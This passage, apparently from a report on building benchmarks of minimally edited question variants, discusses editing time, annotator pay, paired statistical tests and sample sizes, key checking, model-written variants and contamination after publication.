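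Gardner and colleagues recorded how long researchers took to make their contrast sets. For most datasets, the average was one to three minutes per edit, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edited questions. The table gives times for individual datasets. For DROP, Quoref, MATRES and IMDb, the time is the total hours, including checking, divided by the number of edits.

| Dataset | Typical edit | Minutes per edit |
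|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Change a word in a sentence about two photos | 0.5 |
| DROP | Add a reasoning step to a question about a paragraph | 1 |
| NLVR2 | Replace one of the photos | 2 |
| Quoref | Ask for a person's nationality instead of their name | 3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Reverse a claim and relabel the arguments about it | 3 |
| MATRES | Change the order of two events | 4 |
| IMDb | Turn a positive film review into a negative one | 7 |
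| UD English | Make a phrase attach to a different word | 10–15 |

The grammar edits in UD English were slow because few test sentences allowed the right kind of change, and for each one that did, the editor had to find a natural replacement phrase and annotate the sentence's grammar again. For PERSPECTRUM, writing the reversed claim took one minute, and two annotators then checked it by labeling it, which took them a minute each.

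Harder questions take far longer. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected homework and exam problems from university course websites, with the lecturers' solutions. Seventeen experts with at least a master's degree spent 945 hours screening, revising and checking the problems, and kept 449. That is about 2.1 hours per retained question, even though the experts wrote no new questions.

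The total includes time spent on problems that the team later dropped. The experts also checked a step-by-step version of each solution, which a benchmark of edited questions may not need. But someone who writes a hard variant has no lecturer's solution to rely on. Two hours is therefore a reasonable guess for a hard variant.

Part of the experts' work was to list, for use in marking, the quantities that a correct answer to each question must contain and their values. Gao and colleagues then tested two ways of marking one model's answers to the 305 text-only questions. A judge model accepted about 20 wrong answers when it compared each answer with the lecturer's full solution, but only about one when it picked out the listed quantities and compared just those.

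### Pay

Crowd workers can make simple edits cheaply. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rewrite film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs so that a different label applied, without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" in a sports film to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the review's rating from 3 stars to 8. A dataset that combines such rewrites with the originals is called counterfactually augmented data.

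In a pilot, editing a review took about five minutes and editing a sentence took about four. The researchers paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification. They spent $10,778.14 in total, an average of about 94 cents for each of the 2,440 edited reviews and 9,064 edited sentence pairs they kept. At the pilot's speed, a worker who edited reviews earned $7.80 an hour, slightly more than the US federal minimum wage.

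Checking the sentence pairs took more people than writing them. Three other workers judged whether each new label was right, and the researchers looked at every pair the three disagreed on. They discarded about 9% of the data. The researchers read every edit to the reviews themselves and rejected about 2%.

Even these cheap edits exposed serious weaknesses in the models of the time. A small neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on edited reviews. When trained on both, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on edited reviews.

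Expert pay varies widely by country and employer. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks job advertisements for people who write and grade material for AI companies. In the four weeks to 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90 an hour, close to what GPQA's experts earned. The median was $37 on one platform and $114 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports offers of $170 an hour for experts in condensed matter physics. Fortune (2026) found rates from $10 to $150 at one recruitment platform, Mercor.

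Rates elsewhere can be much lower. For *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of legal advice, two experts with master's degrees in law earned $15 an hour. Doctors in Bangladesh who wrote answers for *BanTMedQA* (2026), a medical benchmark, earned 400 to 600 taka an hour, or roughly $3 to $5. That was more per hour than a newly recruited government doctor earned.

Advertised rates may differ from what people earn, and most of these jobs involve training data rather than benchmarks, but the rates are still useful for a rough budget. At $90 an hour, the 945 hours of expert work on *Classroom Final Exam* would cost about $85,000, or $190 per question. The cost per question is about 200 times that of one of Kaushik and colleagues' edits.

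### How many pairs are enough?

A benchmark of edited questions tests each model on matched pairs, and the analysis should make use of the matching. Suppose a model answers 279 pairs, the number in MATH-Perturb, with these invented results:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Seed question right** | 213 | 50 |
| **Seed question wrong** | 6 | 10 |

The model loses 50 questions and gains 6, so its score drops by 44/279, or 15.8 points. The other 223 pairs have no effect on the drop. With *b* pairs right only on the seed question, *c* right only on the variant and *n* pairs in all, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the drop) is

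√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The standard error here is 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the drop is 15.8 points, plus or minus 4.9.

McNemar's test calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce such an uneven split. It ignores the pairs where the model was right both times or wrong both times, which leaves 56 pairs. If the edits made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A set of 56 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 50 to 6 about once in a billion tries.

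Suppose a model answers 30 pairs of questions and gets only the seed question right in four pairs and only the variant right in one. Its score is 10 percentage points lower on the variants, but five coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 4 to 1 in 37.5% of cases (*p* = 0.375), so the result is no real evidence of a drop. Even a 5 to 0 split would have a *p*-value of 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

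Thirty pairs can still reveal a very large effect. A split of 12 to 2 would be a 33-point drop, about the average in *The Riddle Riddle*, with a *p*-value of 0.013. Smaller drops require many more pairs. The next table shows how many pairs give an 80% chance of a significant result, assuming that the model's result differs between the two versions in 20% of the pairs.

| True drop | Pairs needed |
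|---|---|
| 15 points | About 70 |
| 10 points | About 155 |
| 5 points | About 625 |
| 2 points | About 3,900 |

MATH-Perturb has enough questions to detect the drops on its hard variants, but it may have too few to confirm GPT-4o's 5.0-point drop on the simple variants. If GPT-4o got one question right and the other wrong in 20% of the pairs of original and simple variant, the margin of error would be 5.2 points.

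Matching variants to seed questions also reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose a model scores 50% on the seed questions and 40% on the variants, and that it answers only the seed question correctly in 15% of pairs and only the variant correctly in 5%. With 279 matched pairs, the margin of error for the drop is 5.1 points. With 279 seed questions and 279 variants of other questions, it would be 8.2 points, and a team would need about 720 of each to reduce it to 5.1.

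An editor can save more time by writing several variants of one seed question, because they only have to understand it once. The 339 edited BoolQ questions in Gardner and colleagues' study come from only 70 seed questions. But a model that understands a paragraph will tend to answer all the questions about it correctly, so these 339 questions provide less information than 339 questions about different paragraphs. Running the model several times averages out luck in its answers, but does not make up for a small or unusual selection of questions.

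### More questions or better keys?

A larger benchmark reduces chance variation but not the share of wrong keys. Suppose a team has 300 hours, and each variant takes an hour to write and half an hour to check. The team can write 300 variants and check none, or write and check 200. Suppose also that, as in the earlier example of blind re-solving, 8% of unchecked keys are wrong and checking reduces this to 0.4%.

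| | 300 unchecked | 200 checked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error at 80% accuracy | 2.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Wrong keys | 24 | About 1 |
| Largest loss from wrong keys | 8 points | 0.4 points |

Checking the keys raises the standard error by only half a point. Without checking, a model that answers every question correctly scores 8 points too low. A model that is right 80% of the time scores about 6.4 points too low, if it is equally accurate on the questions with wrong keys and its own wrong answers never match those keys. Nearly all of that loss would look like an effect of the edits.

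Disputes between the writer and the checker add to the cost. In the earlier example, they affected 16.8% of the variants. If the team discards all of those, 166 of its 200 variants remain and the standard error rises to 3.1 points, which is still a much smaller problem than a loss of 6.4 points.

If the team combines the two sources of error by adding their squares, checking is worthwhile in this example once more than about 2% of the unchecked keys are wrong. This threshold falls as the benchmark grows, because chance variation shrinks while the loss from wrong keys stays the same. With 3,000 hours instead of 300, it is about 0.6%.

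Checking matters less if the team only wants to rank models, since even the many errors in Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath had little effect on rankings.

Half an hour per check is an assumption, and reported times and payments vary. Annotators for *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for finding relevant documents, took ten minutes to annotate a question and four to validate one. For *CEBaB* (2022), a set of edited reviews, workers earned $0.25 for each edit and $0.35 for validating ten. In *LexPilot*, undergraduates took six minutes to draft a request for legal advice, and each expert took just over a minute to review it. All these checkers had less to do than someone who must solve a competition problem without seeing the key.

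A team that doesn't have time to check every key can check a random sample. With the same 300 hours, it could write 275 variants and check 50 of them. If four of the 50 keys were wrong, the team would estimate an error rate of 8%, although the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. The team would then know roughly how far to trust its scores, but not which of the other 225 keys to correct.

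### Who can write the edits?

Most fluent readers can turn a favourable film review into a hostile one, and Kaushik and colleagues told their workers what the new label should be. Writing hard perturbations of competition problems requires an expert.

Editors can also change the same text in different ways. Kaushik and colleagues had two workers edit each review and compared where they replaced or inserted words. Only about a quarter of the places changed by either worker were changed by both. A benchmark with one variant per seed question therefore also reflects its editors' habits.

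Experts can advise crowd workers instead of writing everything themselves. Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, using new examples of entailment, contradiction and neutrality. They divided the crowd workers into three groups, each of which wrote about 3,500 examples a week for five weeks. The first group worked without advice, the second received new instructions from linguists after each weekly round, and the third also could talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

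After each round, the linguists looked for shortcuts in the new data. They banned words that gave away the label, such as "never" in contradictions and "many" in neutral sentences. They also offered small bonuses for harder tasks, such as writing a true statement that reused none of the main words in the text.

This advice made the data harder to exploit. A model's accuracy was about five points lower on the validated examples written with advice than on those written without it. A model that saw only the second sentence also did worse, though it still scored above chance, so some clues remained.

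Models trained on these examples did no better on two benchmarks from other sources, although they improved on some tests of specific shortcuts. For someone building a test, this failure matters less than the drop in exploitable clues. But harder examples can also be less clear. The other workers confirmed the writer's label for 93.7% of the examples written without advice and 89.8% of those written with it. Parrish and colleagues removed examples with no majority label before measuring difficulty, so unclear labels are unlikely to explain the whole five-point difference in difficulty.

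The linguists spent 10 to 12 hours a week on this work, compared with one hour a week for the group without advice. Parrish and colleagues value the linguists' time at $40 an hour and estimate that the advice raised the cost of an example by 31.2%, from about 38 to 50 cents. The chatroom took another 8 to 10 hours a week and brought the increase to 58.5%, with no measurable benefit. Advising crowd workers is therefore affordable when they can already do the basic task. The experiment did not test whether advice would enable them to write hard questions in mathematics or medicine.

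Some teams test their experts as well as checking their qualifications, because qualified people don't always work carefully. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, candidates took an exam in their field and then completed a trial task under the project's instructions. The organisers excluded people whose work was weak or inconsistent.

### Letting a model write the variants

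Models can now do much of the writing and labelling at low cost. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares ways of labelling opinions in text. Three crowd workers cost £0.41 per example, while models range from about $0.0025 for one the researchers run themselves to $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro. People still have to check the results, so on a hard benchmark most of the cost shifts from writing to checking.

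Checking was quick for *WANLI* (2022), a set of model-written sentence pairs. Workers earned $0.12 for each example they labelled or revised, and their median pay was $22.72 an hour, which implies about 19 seconds per example. Many of their revisions greatly simplified the sentences and brought back known shortcuts, so the researchers accepted a revision only when both workers assigned to an example had revised it.

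Questions in specialist subjects cost more, but still much less than those in *Classroom Final Exam*. For *KoBLEX* (2025), a benchmark of Korean legal questions, GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers. Each legal expert then received about $75 to revise 20 items and evaluate 60, which the researchers estimated would take about 2.5 hours. That averages less than a dollar and two minutes per item, which leaves little time to research an answer independently.

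Automatic checks can miss many faulty edits. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini models to edit pictures of objects in small steps, such as removing one part at a time. Another Gemini model checked each edit and requested up to ten new attempts if it had failed. It also reviewed whole sequences of edits. When the researchers examined 100 random pairs of consecutive pictures, 18 were still faulty. Some lacked the requested change, while in others the editing model had also changed something else, such as adding a part in one place while removing one elsewhere.

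These edits were made to images, so the error rate could be very different for a text benchmark whose questions have changed answers. But a similar fault in a variant would break the minimal-edit rule and could also make the answer key wrong.

If an expert needs half an hour to check each model-written variant, the expert could check 600 in 300 hours. If 18% are faulty, 492 would remain, compared with 200 if people also did the writing. The standard error at 80% accuracy would fall from 2.8 to 1.8 percentage points. But if the model can only write variants that it can also solve, the extra questions may be too easy to test the best models.

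### What happens after publication?

Once a team publishes its variants and their answers, a later model can memorise them just as earlier models memorised the seed questions. In the recite-or-solve example, a model recites answers to 20% of the questions and solves 70% of the rest, so it scores 76% on the seed questions. The table shows how its score on the variants changes as it memorises their answers.

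| Answers recited on the variants | Score on variants | Gap from seed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer on 20% | 56% | 20 points |
| Old answer on 10%, new answer on 10% | 66% | 10 points |
| New answer on 20% | 76% | None |

The model solves problems equally well in all three cases, but its falling gap looks like progress. Its original-answer rate also falls to zero, so neither measure shows that the model hasn't improved. A hard perturbation can also go out of date if models learn the new method from solutions to it.

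Some models in the 2026 rerun of MATH-Perturb came out after the benchmark, so they may have been trained on its variants. Olmo 3 still scored 18 points lower on the hard variants than on the simple ones, so any exposure may have narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The team can keep the variants secret, but it then has to run every model itself or operate a service that does so. If it tests a model on the developer's own servers, the developer receives the questions, though not the key. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outside researchers could audit Humanity's Last Exam because they could read its questions and answers.

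Writing fresh variants for each edition avoids most of these problems, but 200 new checked variants cost $27,000 per edition, at 1.5 hours per variant and $90 an hour. New editions also make progress harder to measure. For a model with 80% accuracy, the difference between its scores on two separate sets of 200 has a standard error of 4.0 points, so a change of less than about 8 points could come from the choice of questions alone. Running older models on the new edition would show whether it is harder than the last.

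Templates can produce new numbers at almost no cost, so they are the cheapest way to keep testing for memorised answers, but they don't test for memorised methods.

A team can also publish a random half of its variants and keep the other half secret, so that the two halves are comparable. Outsiders can then inspect the public half, and a model that does much better on it than on the secret half has probably seen it. Detecting a small difference takes many variants. With 140 in each half and a model that scores about 80%, only a difference of more than about 9 points would be statistically significant.
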